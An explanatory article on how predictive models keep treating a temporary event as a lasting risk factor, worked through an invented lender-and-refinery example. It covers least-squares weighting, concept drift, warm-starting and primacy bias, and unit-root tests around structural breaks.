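# How learned models turn a past event into a lasting risk factor, and how to detect it

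## What does it mean for a model to mistake a past event for a lasting risk?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown from information already available. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will fall behind, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and some courts to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that would have made the smallest errors on a set of past records, called the *training data*. Each record pairs one or more *features*, the model's inputs, with an *outcome*, which the model predicts. For a loan, the features might be the borrower's income and debts, and the outcome might be whether the borrower paid on time.

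The training procedure uses only the correlations between features and outcomes. It isn't given the reason for a correlation or told whether that reason still exists. This matters when the reason was an event, such as a crash, an epidemic, a crime wave or a change in the law. These events can link a feature to a bad outcome for a few months or years, and the records from that time stay in the training data after the link has gone.

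A model mistakes a past event for a lasting risk when the event linked a feature to an outcome for a time, the link has ended, and the model still uses the feature as a sign of risk. If the link has not ended, the feature still indicates risk and the model is correct to use it, while a feature with no weight has no effect on the model's predictions. A feature that meets all three conditions is a *stale feature*, and the stretch of training data in which the event had its effect is the *event window*. "Mistake" here means a weight that is wrong for present conditions, not a false belief.

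### A lender and a refinery

In an invented example, a lender works in many districts of one region and has 36 months of data, with the same number of rows for each month. The feature is a district's fuel price and the outcome is its late-payment rate, both relative to the regional average.

A refinery closure disrupted the region in months 1 to 3, the oldest in the file. Differences in fuel price between districts grew to five times their normal size, and people lost their jobs in the districts with the most expensive fuel. As a result, a district's late-payment rate was 2 units above average for each unit its fuel price was above average, so the line relating the feature (fuel price) to the outcome (late payment) has a slope of 2. In the other 33 months the slope is 0. Fuel prices still differ slightly between districts, but the differences don't predict who pays late.

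The lender now fits one straight line to all 36 months and uses it to judge loans in month 37. The first two conditions hold by construction. The third depends on the line's slope, which is hard to predict from the closure's one-in-twelve share of the rows.

### Regimes, breaks and drift

People who fit a model usually assume that the future will resemble the training data. One version of that assumption is *stationarity*, which means that the statistical properties of a series stay the same over time. Kleiber (2017), in *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series*, distinguishes a weak form, in which the average, the variance and the correlations between dates stay constant, from a strict form, in which the whole distribution does. The daily count of heads in a hundred tosses of the same coin is stationary, unlike the population of a growing town.

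A *structural break* is a date when the process that generates the data changes. Kleiber illustrates it with the yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970. A model with one constant level fits badly because nearly all the early flows lie above that level and most of those after about 1900 lie below it. A model with a single break in 1898 fits well, and Kleiber attributes the break to the Aswan dam.

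A *regime* is the period between two breaks. For example, New Zealand's government introduced and later repealed a subsidy for electric cars, so buyers faced different prices before, during and after it. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) looks for break dates in the country's vehicle registrations with a standard method. The method compares the possible ways to divide the series into segments and chooses the division with the smallest total squared deviation from the segment averages. The study required each segment to last at least ten months so that it would contain enough observations. Under that rule, the lender's three-month closure would be too short to count as a separate regime.

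The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) covers models in which a break changes some coefficients but not others. Similarly, a lender's model could contain one outdated feature among a dozen that are still valid.

If X is the features and Y is the outcome, P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a shop's customers grow older on average but customers of any given age buy what they always bought. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input now implies a different risk. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes products a and b in equal amounts, with 10% of each defective. The factory then improves product a, and its defect rate falls to 5%. This changes P(Y |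 X) for product a but leaves P(X) the same, since the factory still makes equal amounts of each.

In the lender's data, the price differences shrank to a fifth of their width after month 3, which is a change in P(X). The slope also fell from 2 to 0, which is a change in P(Y | X), and only this second change makes the feature stale.

Researchers define "concept drift" differently. Webb and colleagues apply it to any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, as does the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), which treats covariate shift as one type. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, reserve the term for changes in P(Y | X). The narrower definition suits this subject better because a correct rule for P(Y | X) stays correct when only the mix of inputs changes.

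Sources also disagree about whether seasonal changes count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts drift to changes that nobody could foresee, which excludes hot summers and cold winters, while Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. Under either definition, a link that returns every winter is not obsolete in July. If the refinery shut for maintenance each January and the same layoffs followed, the lender would need to model the recurring pattern rather than remove it.

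The nearest existing name for a short event window is what Webb and colleagues call *blip drift*, in which a different relationship replaces the dominant one very briefly. They give the example of Cyber Monday, the one-day online sale after Thanksgiving, when a shop's figures look unlike those of almost any other day. They separate a blip from an outlier. An outlier is a single record that does not fit its surroundings, whereas the records in a blip fit one another. The same is true of the rows from the lender's first three months, and a check that hunts for odd individual rows could pass every one of them. (An event window can also last for years, and then "blip" is the wrong word.)

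### What "spurious" can mean

"Spurious" may be the wrong word for the lender's fuel-price link. The word has at least two established senses, and a stale feature need not fit either.

In the first sense, the usual one in statistics, a correlation is spurious when no causal path runs from one quantity to the other. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) uses the stock example of ice cream and crime, which rise together because hot days raise both. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of correlation analysis, made a related observation, reproduced on a slide titled *Pearson's Shock*, that a mixture of dissimilar groups can show a correlation that none of the groups shows on its own. Pooling several years of records creates such a mixture. If fuel prices and late payments were both higher throughout one year than the next, they would correlate in the pooled file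 even if they were unrelated within each year. The lender avoids this problem by measuring both quantities relative to the average, which removes changes common to all districts.

The second sense is coincidence, and it dates back to Yule's 1926 paper, *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* Yule compared the yearly share of English marriages performed by the Church of England with the death rate over the 46 years from 1866 to 1911, and found a correlation of 0.9512. By the ordinary test, this was 6.45 standard errors from zero, and the odds against its arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule still judged it "simply a fluke" and believed that a much longer record would show no appreciable correlation.

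Yule explained that the ordinary test assumes independent draws, but the values in these series were not independent, since both series fell more or less steadily for decades. He illustrated this with two identical sine curves, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each curve is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. He calculated the correlations an observer would find in a short stretch chosen at random, and the most common values were those furthest from the true value of zero.

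Using a longer record works for curves that repeat, but it fails for a *random walk*, a series in which each value is the last one plus a random step. As Zhu and Xie (2026) note in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Peter Phillips showed in 1986 that correlations between independent random walks do not fade as the record grows; in the long-record limit their standard deviation is about 0.49. Zhu and Xie proved a similar result for distance correlation, which also picks up curved relationships. In their simulations its mean was 0.510 for walks of 50 points and 0.500 for walks of 5,000. For the random steps themselves, before they were added up, the mean fell from 0.244 to 0.025. Each step stays in every later value of a walk, so a longer record adds far less new information than its length suggests. Yule's remark therefore describes well what he meant by a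 fluke, but it is a less reliable guide to what more data will do.

The link the lender found between fuel prices and late payments in months 1 to 3 was real. It had a mechanism, appeared across many districts, and would have continued during a longer closure. But it was not directly causal, since layoffs caused the late payments and high fuel prices only marked where the layoffs were. Suppose instead that high fuel prices had themselves made commuters fall behind on payments during the closure, because their overtime had vanished and their savings were gone. Fuel price would then have caused late payments for three months and stopped causing them once overtime returned, so the feature would be just as stale.

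Some causal effects change over time. Rosenzweig and Udry (2020), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, studied the returns to farm investment in India and Ghana, to small businesses in Sri Lanka and to schooling in Indonesia, and found that they fluctuated significantly from one period to another, partly with rainfall and prices. In two of their cases described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, drought reduced the effect of programmes to raise farm productivity, and higher oil prices increased the effect of school building on Indonesian wages. A feature that was shown to be causal in one year may therefore not have the same effect in the next, even if the original measurement was perfect.

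Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" in a third sense, and this is the one that fits a stale feature. It means *not valid for the period of use*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a similar idea by splitting the inputs into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks during training, but it carries no such information in deployment. The paper is about choosing among optimisation algorithms, not about old events, but relative fuel price meets its definition precisely.

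Arjovsky and colleagues also show why fitting favours such features. Suppose the outcome Y is its cause X₁ plus random noise of variance σ², and Y leaves a trace X₂, which is Y plus noise of variance 1. A prediction from X₁ alone has the coefficient 1, whatever σ² is. A least-squares prediction from both puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the trace. When σ² is 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the trace. This fit is correct for those conditions, because the trace is the better predictor. If σ² later drops to 0.1, the correct weights become 0.91 on the cause and 0.09 on the trace, but the old model still puts most of its weight on the trace.

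Holzinger and Colletti found something similar in models trained on real school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts and then tested on data from later years. The features that gave a model its high accuracy within the training period often changed the most afterwards.

This third sense requires stating the conditions to which a correlation should generalise. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 works in depth and note that researchers ask for correlations that generalise but rarely specify to what. No correlation holds under all conceivable conditions, so without a stated target every feature is spurious. The lender has to specify a target, in this case month 37 onwards with the refinery open. If the refinery closes again, the fuel price might well become informative again.

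### Three cases that look similar

Ordinary overfitting is the problem most easily confused with a stale feature. A flexible model can fit accidents in its training rows, such as a link between late payment and the last digit of an account number. Such a link disappears in new rows from the same months, just as the correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality in Bell and Wang's example disappeared in a new sample. The fuel-price link would still appear in new rows from the months affected by the refinery closure, so the usual test for overfitting misses it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people commonly shuffle records before splitting them into training and test sets, which makes the two sets alike and discards the evidence of what varies. In the lender's case, both sets would contain the closure in about the same proportion, so relying on the fuel-price link would improve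 the model's score on both.

A confounded correlation can also be stable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because the moon governs both. Moving the water would not brighten the sky, so the link is spurious in the statistical sense, but it predicts well and will continue to. Moneda describes a model that identifies which football club a news article is about from the players it mentions. The link between player and club is not accidental either, but it lasts only until the player transfers. For prediction, the two links differ in how long they last, and knowing whether a link is causal is not enough to determine that.

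Some events do have lasting effects. The flow of the Nile fell after 1898 and stayed lower until the record ends in 1970, so a forecaster who treated the drop as temporary would have overestimated the flow for seventy years. If the layoffs in the lender's region had left households in debt long after the refinery reopened, the districts hit hardest might still be paying late in month 30, and the lender would be right to account for that. A lender can't tell from an event's date whether its effects last. It needs outcomes from after the event, and this lender is unusually lucky to have 33 months of them.

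## How can a few months of data dominate what a model learns?

The three months of the refinery closure affect the lender's fitted line more than the 33 quiet months do. The slope was 2 in those three months and 0 in the rest, so the average monthly slope is 0.17. The line fitted to all 36 months has a slope of 1.39 because of how *least squares*, the standard method of fitting a line, weights the rows.

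### Rows count by how far the feature spreads

Least squares picks the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors. Let x be a district's fuel price in a given month and y its late-payment rate, both relative to that month's regional average. Both then average zero within every month, and the best slope is the sum of xy over all rows divided by the sum of x².

Both sums can be split by period. Take a period with n rows, in which the feature has variance v (the average of x²) and a line fitted to that period alone would have slope b. Its rows contribute n·v to the sum of x² and n·v·b to the sum of xy. Adding up the periods gives

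pooled slope = Σ(n·v·b) / Σ(n·v).

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the period slopes, and each period's weight is its number of rows times the variance of the feature in that period.

Every month has the same number of rows, so the number of months can replace n. Price differences were five times as wide during the closure, which makes their variance 25 times as large. The closure therefore gets a weight of 3 × 25 = 75, and the quiet months get 33 × 1 = 33. The closure's share is 75/108, or 69%, so the fitted slope is 2 × 75/108 = 1.39. In month 37, the lender would predict late payments 1.39 units above average for a district whose fuel costs one unit more than average, although that district is no riskier than its neighbours.

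Judged by squared error, the line's slope of 1.39 is a good compromise. A slope of 0 suits the quiet months, but during the closure it gives an error of 10 units for a district with fuel 5 units above average, which becomes 100 when squared. In the units used above, the total squared error from a wrong slope is 300 at slope 0, 132 at slope 2 and 92 at slope 1.39.

Waiting helps, but slowly. After 36 more quiet months the closure still has a weight of 75/(75 + 69), or 52%, and the slope is 1.04. To bring it down to 0.1 the lender would need 1,425 quiet months, almost 119 years. (Discounting old rows would be faster, at the cost of whatever else those rows contain.)

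The economist Joshua Angrist published a version of this result in 1998. Juodis and Weidner (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*, give a general form, in which the weights are the variance of the feature once the control variables are held fixed. In the lender's case, the control variable is the month. They also warn that this reading applies only to a model with one feature. With several, the coefficient on one can pick up part of the effect of another, so the 69% is only a guide in a model with a dozen inputs. If the figures had been raw instead of relative, a general rise in prices and late payments during the closure would have added to the slope. Such a shift can also make a shock look longer-lasting than it was.

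An event can gain weight without producing any extreme values. If a yes/no feature is "yes" in a share p of the rows, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that, for yes/no treatments, this is why groups split evenly between treated and untreated count most, while groups where almost everyone or almost no one is treated count little. Suppose the lender records whether a borrower has asked for emergency relief, and 1% of borrowers do so in a normal month but 50% do during the closure. The variance rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, again a roughly 25-fold increase.

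### Why more rows and shrinkage don't fix it

*Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) traces the odd weights to a misspecified model that imposes a single slope on groups whose slopes differ. A bigger sample of the same months doesn't correct that misspecification. If the lender had ten times as many districts, every n in the formula would be ten times larger and the factor would cancel. The slope would still be about 1.39, with a narrower margin of error.

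A *shrinkage penalty* is the usual remedy for a model that fits its training data too closely. The common form, called ridge regression or an L2 penalty, adds λ times the squared slope to the total that the fitting procedure minimises. The best slope is then the sum of xy divided by (the sum of x² + λ). For fuel price, in monthly units, the sum of xy is 150 and the sum of x² is 108, so setting λ to 36 lowers the slope from 1.39 to 1.04.

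If the model also includes a second feature, household debt, which is uncorrelated with fuel price, has a variance of 1 in all 36 months and really does predict late payment, the same penalty cuts debt's slope in half, because its sum of x² is only 36. The stale fuel-price slope shrinks by only a quarter, because the closure inflated its sum of x² and a larger sum reduces shrinkage. Lenders who first rescale all features to the same variance remove this difference, but both slopes then shrink by the same proportion, so the penalty still doesn't separate the stale feature from the valid one. Without rescaling, a penalty large enough to bring the fuel-price slope down to 0.1 would leave debt with 2.5% of its proper slope.

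Tuning the penalty on randomly held-out rows won't help either, since those rows include the closure too and favour a slope near 1.39.

### Logistic regression, trees and neural networks

*Logistic regression* predicts a probability by passing a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. The pooling argument still applies, except that each row counts roughly in proportion to x² times q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of late payment, so rows with a probability close to 0 or 1 count for very little. If the closure raised the share of late payers from 2% to 20%, q(1 − q) rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Rows from a crisis that makes bad outcomes more common can therefore get eight times the weight, on top of the factor of 25. This is approximate because the weights depend on the fitted curve itself.

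A *decision tree* splits the records at thresholds and predicts the average outcome in each final group. A *neural network* combines many simple units with adjustable weights and can fit almost any curve. Neither has to use the same slope at every fuel price, so with enough rows both can approximate the average outcome at each price, which changes where the error falls. The table assumes that price differences follow a bell curve in both periods.

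| Fuel price above average | Straight line predicts | Flexible model predicts | True value in month 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 units | 2.78 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 units | 4.17 | 3.47 | 0 |

The closure accounts for only 3% of the rows with a price 1 unit above average, but 58% of the rows with a price 3 units above average. The flexible model is therefore almost right about ordinary districts, but its predictions for extreme ones are almost as wrong as the linear model's. This error could go unnoticed for years, until a fuel tax or a storm pushed prices in some district up again without causing job losses.

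A more flexible model doesn't help with the emergency-relief flag, because the flag has only two values and 82% of the flagged records come from the closure. A tree that splits on the flag therefore bases its prediction for anyone who asks for relief today mostly on closure-era outcomes.

Neural networks also learn some patterns sooner than others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies small networks that can use either a simple misleading feature or a more complex valid one, and proves that the easier the misleading feature is, the later the valid one emerges. In its experiments, the networks kept the misleading feature even after learning the valid one, using separate groups of units for each. The theory covers misleading features in general and doesn't model a link that ends partway through training, but it suggests that a network can learn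 a better predictor without dropping an old one.

### Features that give away the date

A flexible model can also combine fuel price with another feature that separates the closure's rows from the rest. Deleting the date column doesn't prevent this, because sequential loan numbers also reveal the month. The version of the application software might too, as might the code of the testing laboratory in a hospital's records.

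The effect depends on which values appear in later data. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, numbered in order, and a tree learns to use fuel price only for loans numbered up to 3,000. This is harmless and even useful, because every new loan has a higher number and the tree ignores its fuel price. But if the closure had come in months 34 to 36 instead of months 1 to 3, the tree would have learned to use fuel price for all loans numbered above 33,000, which would include every future loan.

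Codes and versions are worse in one respect, because they can stay in use. For example, a laboratory might open during an epidemic and at first test only patients who are already very ill. Its code would then predict death in the training data. A year later the laboratory might be running routine blood tests, but the model would still raise the predicted risk for every patient whose sample went there.

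Meaningless identifiers sometimes carry predictive information. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe their winning entry in the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest on the early detection of breast cancer. Their list of its most important components begins with the discovery that the patient identifier helped to predict the outcome. A patient number has no medical content, so the information presumably came from how someone assembled the file, though not necessarily from dates.

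More ordinary columns can also reveal when a record was made. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) used a classifier to predict which of two records of the same loan, patient or machine came first. An AUC of 0.5 here means guessing, and 1 means a perfect ordering. For mortgages, the AUC was 0.834 with all features and 0.549 without balance, loan age and remaining term. For intensive-care patients, it was 0.718, and still 0.634 when the classifier saw only how often staff had taken each measurement, not the results. The AUC was 0.598 for hard drives and 0.527 for ship tracks, the latter close to guessing.

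Time in the intensive-care data is measured from admission, so the score for that data reflects the stage of a stay, not the calendar date. The test also compares two records of the same unit, so any feature that stays fixed for that unit scores exactly 0.5. For example, a mortgage's fixed interest rate can't show which of two records of the same loan is older. But it may well show which year the bank made the loan, which is the information that matters if an event affected only one year's loans.

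### Retraining from the old weights

So far, we have assumed that the lender fits each new model from scratch. Many organisations instead continue training the existing model when new data arrive, which takes less computation. This is called *warm-starting*.

The feature's spread also affects how fast the model learns. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. For the lender's line, each step closes a fraction of the gap between the current slope and the slope in the data, in proportion to the feature's variance. A step size that closes 25% of the gap during the closure closes only 1% in a quiet month. Starting from 0, the slope would get 90% of the way to 2 in eight steps during the closure, but undoing 90% of that change in quiet months would take about 230 steps.

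With enough training steps on quiet data, though, a line's slope returns to 0, because there is only one best slope and the starting point doesn't affect it. A neural network can settle on many different solutions, and which one it reaches can depend on where it started.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier, an 18-layer ResNet, on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and then continued on the full set. It classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the same network trained on the full set from a random start. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%, while on an easier set of house numbers they were nearly equal (93.5% and 93.6%). Starting from a partly trained model did not significantly harm logistic regression on any of the three sets,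 as expected for a model with a single best solution.

The two halves in this experiment were a random split of the same data, so the data had not drifted. Training in two stages was enough to cause the loss, and even a few passes over the first half did some damage. Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap, but training with them took about as long as starting from scratch. An L2 penalty narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Their own fix, *shrink and perturb*, multiplies all the old weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues.

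A similar problem occurs in *reinforcement learning*, where a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call it the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give too much weight to first experiences. They collected 100 data points with an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot, updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, and then trained it normally. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more data points.

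Bad data could have caused the failure, since an agent that performs poorly also explores poorly. To check, researchers took another agent that had failed because it was updated too many times per step, and gave its stored experience to a fresh network. The fresh network learned the task quickly, so the data were good enough, but the first network could no longer make use of them. Periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience raised the typical score from 501 to 656 on one set of control tasks, and from 0.380 to 0.478 on an Atari games benchmark. L2 penalties and dropout, both standard guards against overfitting, did not have the same effect.

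Later researchers have partly changed the explanation. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the field has moved from "early overfitting" towards causes that can be measured inside the network, such as units that never activate and weights that grow too large. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle, Sokar and colleagues focus on the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. When that ratio falls, the network can still adjust its outputs but hardly changes its internal features. They repeated the warm-start test on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in the first stage. When they raised the ratio again for the second stage and kept the weights from growing, final accuracy was the same in all three cases.

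Other fixes are less dependable. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that an L2 penalty let most small warm-started networks outperform networks trained from scratch, but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16. The result for small networks is more favourable than Ash and Adams's. In *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026), where a network keeps training on a growing dataset, the best way to warm-start varied by task.

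A network's size relative to its data seems to protect it from the lasting effects of early training. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained small image networks on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correct ones. Narrow networks ended up much worse than identical networks that had seen correct labels from the start, but in wide networks the gap nearly vanished. When they trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English, models of every size finished with a higher error on English than models that had started with English. The language models were larger than the image networks but also had more data to fit, so they had little spare capacity.

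Early data can also have a lasting effect on fine-tuned language models. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), a model overfitted to a single early batch of mathematics problems did not recover after training on all the rest. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers leaves a language model's internal features largely unchanged and improves performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. In a companion experiment on images of digits, the more the early data had neglected some digits, the longer the network later took to learn them. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave image networks different early tasks and then identical later data. Each network's later changes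 followed the directions set by its own early tasks more than they followed comparable random directions.

Primacy bias differs from a stale feature. These experiments mostly measure how well a network learns later material, and that can suffer even when the old pattern has gone from its outputs. By the end of training, for example, Harwani and Zheng's small networks had lost most of their accuracy on the early random labels, yet they still did worse on the correct ones. A lender who warm-starts a network after the closure might therefore find no sign of the fuel-price link in its predictions and still have a worse model than one trained from scratch. But training from scratch on all 36 months gives the closure's rows their full weight again.

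### Does the type of model matter?

Holzinger and Colletti compared many architectures on three tasks with dated data: classifying the sex of the person in 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from the text of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and assigning subjects to scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025. For each cutoff date, they trained a model on everything up to that date and tested it on every period, earlier and later. They repeated this with five random seeds for the portraits and three for the texts. *Decay* is the difference between a model's score on the last period it trained on and its average score on later periods.

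On the portraits, convolutional networks, which build their features from small patches of the image, had the highest accuracy within the training period, up to about 92.8%. The two larger versions were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy later, falling by 13.7 and 13.9 points. The smallest plain network, whose design doesn't take into account which pixels are near each other, lost 7.1 points. Networks pretrained on other images, with only a final layer fitted to the portraits, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

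Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. This is true of decay, but the models rank differently on how many future predictions they get right, which is what a lender cares about. The two larger convolutional networks averaged 79.0% and 78.4% on future years, the best of all 21 models. The plain network averaged only 62.3%, and it decayed slowly because it had less accuracy to lose.

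On the reviews, too, the most stable model, a pretrained encoder called DeBERTa-v3, had a higher average error on future reviews (0.849) than the model that decayed most, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word (0.824). Stability on one task also did not guarantee stability on another. On the abstracts, DeBERTa-v3 had the second-largest decay, losing 6.5 points, while the models trained for the task lost between 2.7 and 3.4.

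Decay also depends on the years involved. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost about 17 points on later years, but those trained up to 1978 gained about 5, apparently because the later portraits were easier to classify. The architectures also differed in size, and on the portraits the smallest versions of several types decayed less than the larger ones, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from size. Since each model trained on all the years before its cutoff, its decay reflects a mix of changes in hairstyle, clothing and image quality, and can't be traced to any single event.

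## How can one shock make all shocks look lasting?

Many models of sales, unemployment and share prices forecast a series from its own past values. Such a model has to estimate *persistence*, which is how long the effect of a surprise lasts. A single large event in the record can raise that estimate, and the model then applies it to every later surprise, including small ones that fade within a day. This error differs from the one caused by a stale feature, which makes a model wrong about particular districts, patients or borrowers.

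### Noise that appears to have a memory

The simplest model of this kind is a *first-order autoregression*:

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here xₜ is today's value, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, c is a constant and εₜ is today's *shock*, the part nobody could have predicted from the past. The coefficient φ measures persistence. If φ is 0.5, half of today's shock is left tomorrow and a quarter the day after. If φ is 0, none of it is left tomorrow. If φ is exactly 1, the series has a *unit root*, and the full effect of every shock lasts forever, as in a random walk. In a long record, the least-squares estimate of φ equals the *lag-one autocorrelation*, the correlation between each value and the one before it.

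Suppose a lender counts the late payments in its region each day for 1,000 days. The count varies around a fixed average, and one day's deviation from it doesn't help predict the next day's, so the true φ is 0. But a refinery closure raises the average for 100 consecutive days.

Let v be the variance of the daily noise, s the closure's share of the days and d the rise in the average. The mean of the whole record is then s × d above the normal level. Closure days lie (1 − s)d above that mean on average, and the other days lie s × d below it. The shift therefore adds s(1 − s)²d² + (1 − s)s²d² to the variance, which simplifies to s(1 − s)d². The noise adds nothing to the covariance between neighbouring days, because it is independent from day to day. But both days in a pair have the same average, except in the two pairs at the start and end of the closure, so the shift adds s(1 − s)d² to the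 covariance as well. Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives

lag-one autocorrelation = s(1 − s)d² / (v + s(1 − s)d²).

If the closure raises the average by five standard deviations of the noise for a tenth of the record, then s(1 − s)d² = 0.09 × 25v = 2.25v, and the autocorrelation is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. The model therefore forecasts that 69% of any new shock will remain after one day, 48% after two days and 33% after three, although the correct figure is zero on all three days.

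A rise of two standard deviations gives an autocorrelation of 0.26, and a rise of ten gives 0.90. The same formula applies if the average never returns to normal, with s as the share of days after the change. Adding quiet days reduces the estimate, but a 100-day closure still produces an autocorrelation of 0.20 in a record of 10,000 days.

Least squares gives this φ because it greatly reduces the squared error during the closure. With v set to 1, a constant forecast at the record's mean has an average squared error of 21.3 on closure days, and the autoregression cuts that to 3.4. After the closure, the lender has only ordinary days to forecast, and on those days the autoregression does worse. Its average squared error is 1.50, compared with 1.25 for the constant forecast and 1 for the correct one.

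Adding more past days to the model doesn't help. Days two, three or four apart also nearly always have the same average, so their correlation is about 0.69. A model that uses the last four days gives each day a weight of about 0.225, and the weights sum to 0.90. The one-day model predicts that a shock of 1 unit will add 2.25 units in total over all later days, while the four-day model predicts 9.

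Hillebrand (2004), in *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, explains the effect geometrically. On a plot of each value against the one before it, the values from each regime form a cluster centred on the 45-degree line. A single line fitted to all the clusters has to pass near their centres, so its slope is close to 1 whatever the slope inside each cluster. In one simulated series of 9,000 values, the average rose twice, each time by about seven standard deviations of the noise. The persistence was about 0.30 within each third of the series, but 0.98 when Hillebrand fitted one model to the whole series.

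The estimate approaches 1 only if the segments are long and the jump is large relative to the noise. In the lender's record, the estimate stays at 0.69 however long the segments are, provided the closure keeps its one-tenth share. Hillebrand's theorem, which puts the estimate at 1 whenever the segments are long enough, is therefore too strong. In Hillebrand's own simulations, the estimates approached 1 only as the jump grew.

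### The crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973

Economists have argued about this problem since the 1980s because it affects how they understand recessions. If national output has a unit root, an ordinary recession lowers it permanently, but if output is *trend-stationary*, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed growth path, the loss is temporary.

The usual way to test whether shocks are permanent is the Dickey–Fuller test, which assumes a unit root and rejects it only if the estimated φ is far enough below 1. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 long US series, including output, prices and wages, and found a unit root in every one except unemployment (Byrne and Perman, 2006, *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*). Many economists concluded that shocks were usually permanent.

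Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests could not support that conclusion. If a series fluctuates around a trend that has changed just once, a single straight line fits the trend badly and leaves long runs of values above or below it. These runs look like shocks that take decades to fade, so the estimated φ is close to 1 and the test can't reject a unit root. More data may not help, because if the slope changed partway through, the gaps between the broken trend and the single line grow with the length of the record, while the ordinary fluctuations stay the same size.

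Perron therefore devised tests that allow for one break, whether or not the series has a unit root. For Nelson and Plosser's data, he placed the break at the 1929 crash, as a sudden change in level. For quarterly US output after the Second World War, he placed it at the 1973 oil price shock, as a change in the growth rate. With these breaks included, he rejected the unit root in postwar output and in 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series, all except consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money. (Byrne and Perman count 10 of 13, leaving out unemployment.)

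In Perron's account, only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had lasting effects. The mistake was to infer from these two events that ordinary shocks last as well. A forecaster who corrected this mistake would keep the lower level of output after 1929 and the slower growth after 1973, but would expect output to recover from the next ordinary recession.

His conclusion assumes, as he openly states, that the two events came from outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. One could argue that the 1929 shock was a very large draw from the same distribution as every other year's shock, in which case its permanence would be evidence about whether the others were permanent too.

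### When the data choose the date

A second objection is that Perron treated the break dates as known in advance, but economists suspect a break in 1973 because they have already seen the slow growth that followed. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, make this point, as do Zivot and Andrews (1990, journal version 1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. Someone who picks the most favourable of dozens of dates will sometimes find what looks like a broken trend in a random walk, so a fair test requires stronger evidence to account for the search.

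Zivot and Andrews tried every possible break date, kept the one least favourable to the unit root and worked out how extreme the result had to be to reject it after such a search. By Byrne and Perman's count, this test with thresholds meant for very long records rejected the unit root in six of the 13 series. With thresholds simulated for records of realistic length, it rejected the unit root in only three: industrial production, nominal output and real output. For those three, the evidence against a unit root was stronger than Perron had found. Banerjee and colleagues applied similar methods to postwar output in seven rich countries and rejected the unit root in favour of a shifted trend only for Japan. In three of the countries, the best description included both lasting shocks and a growth rate that fell in the early 1970s.

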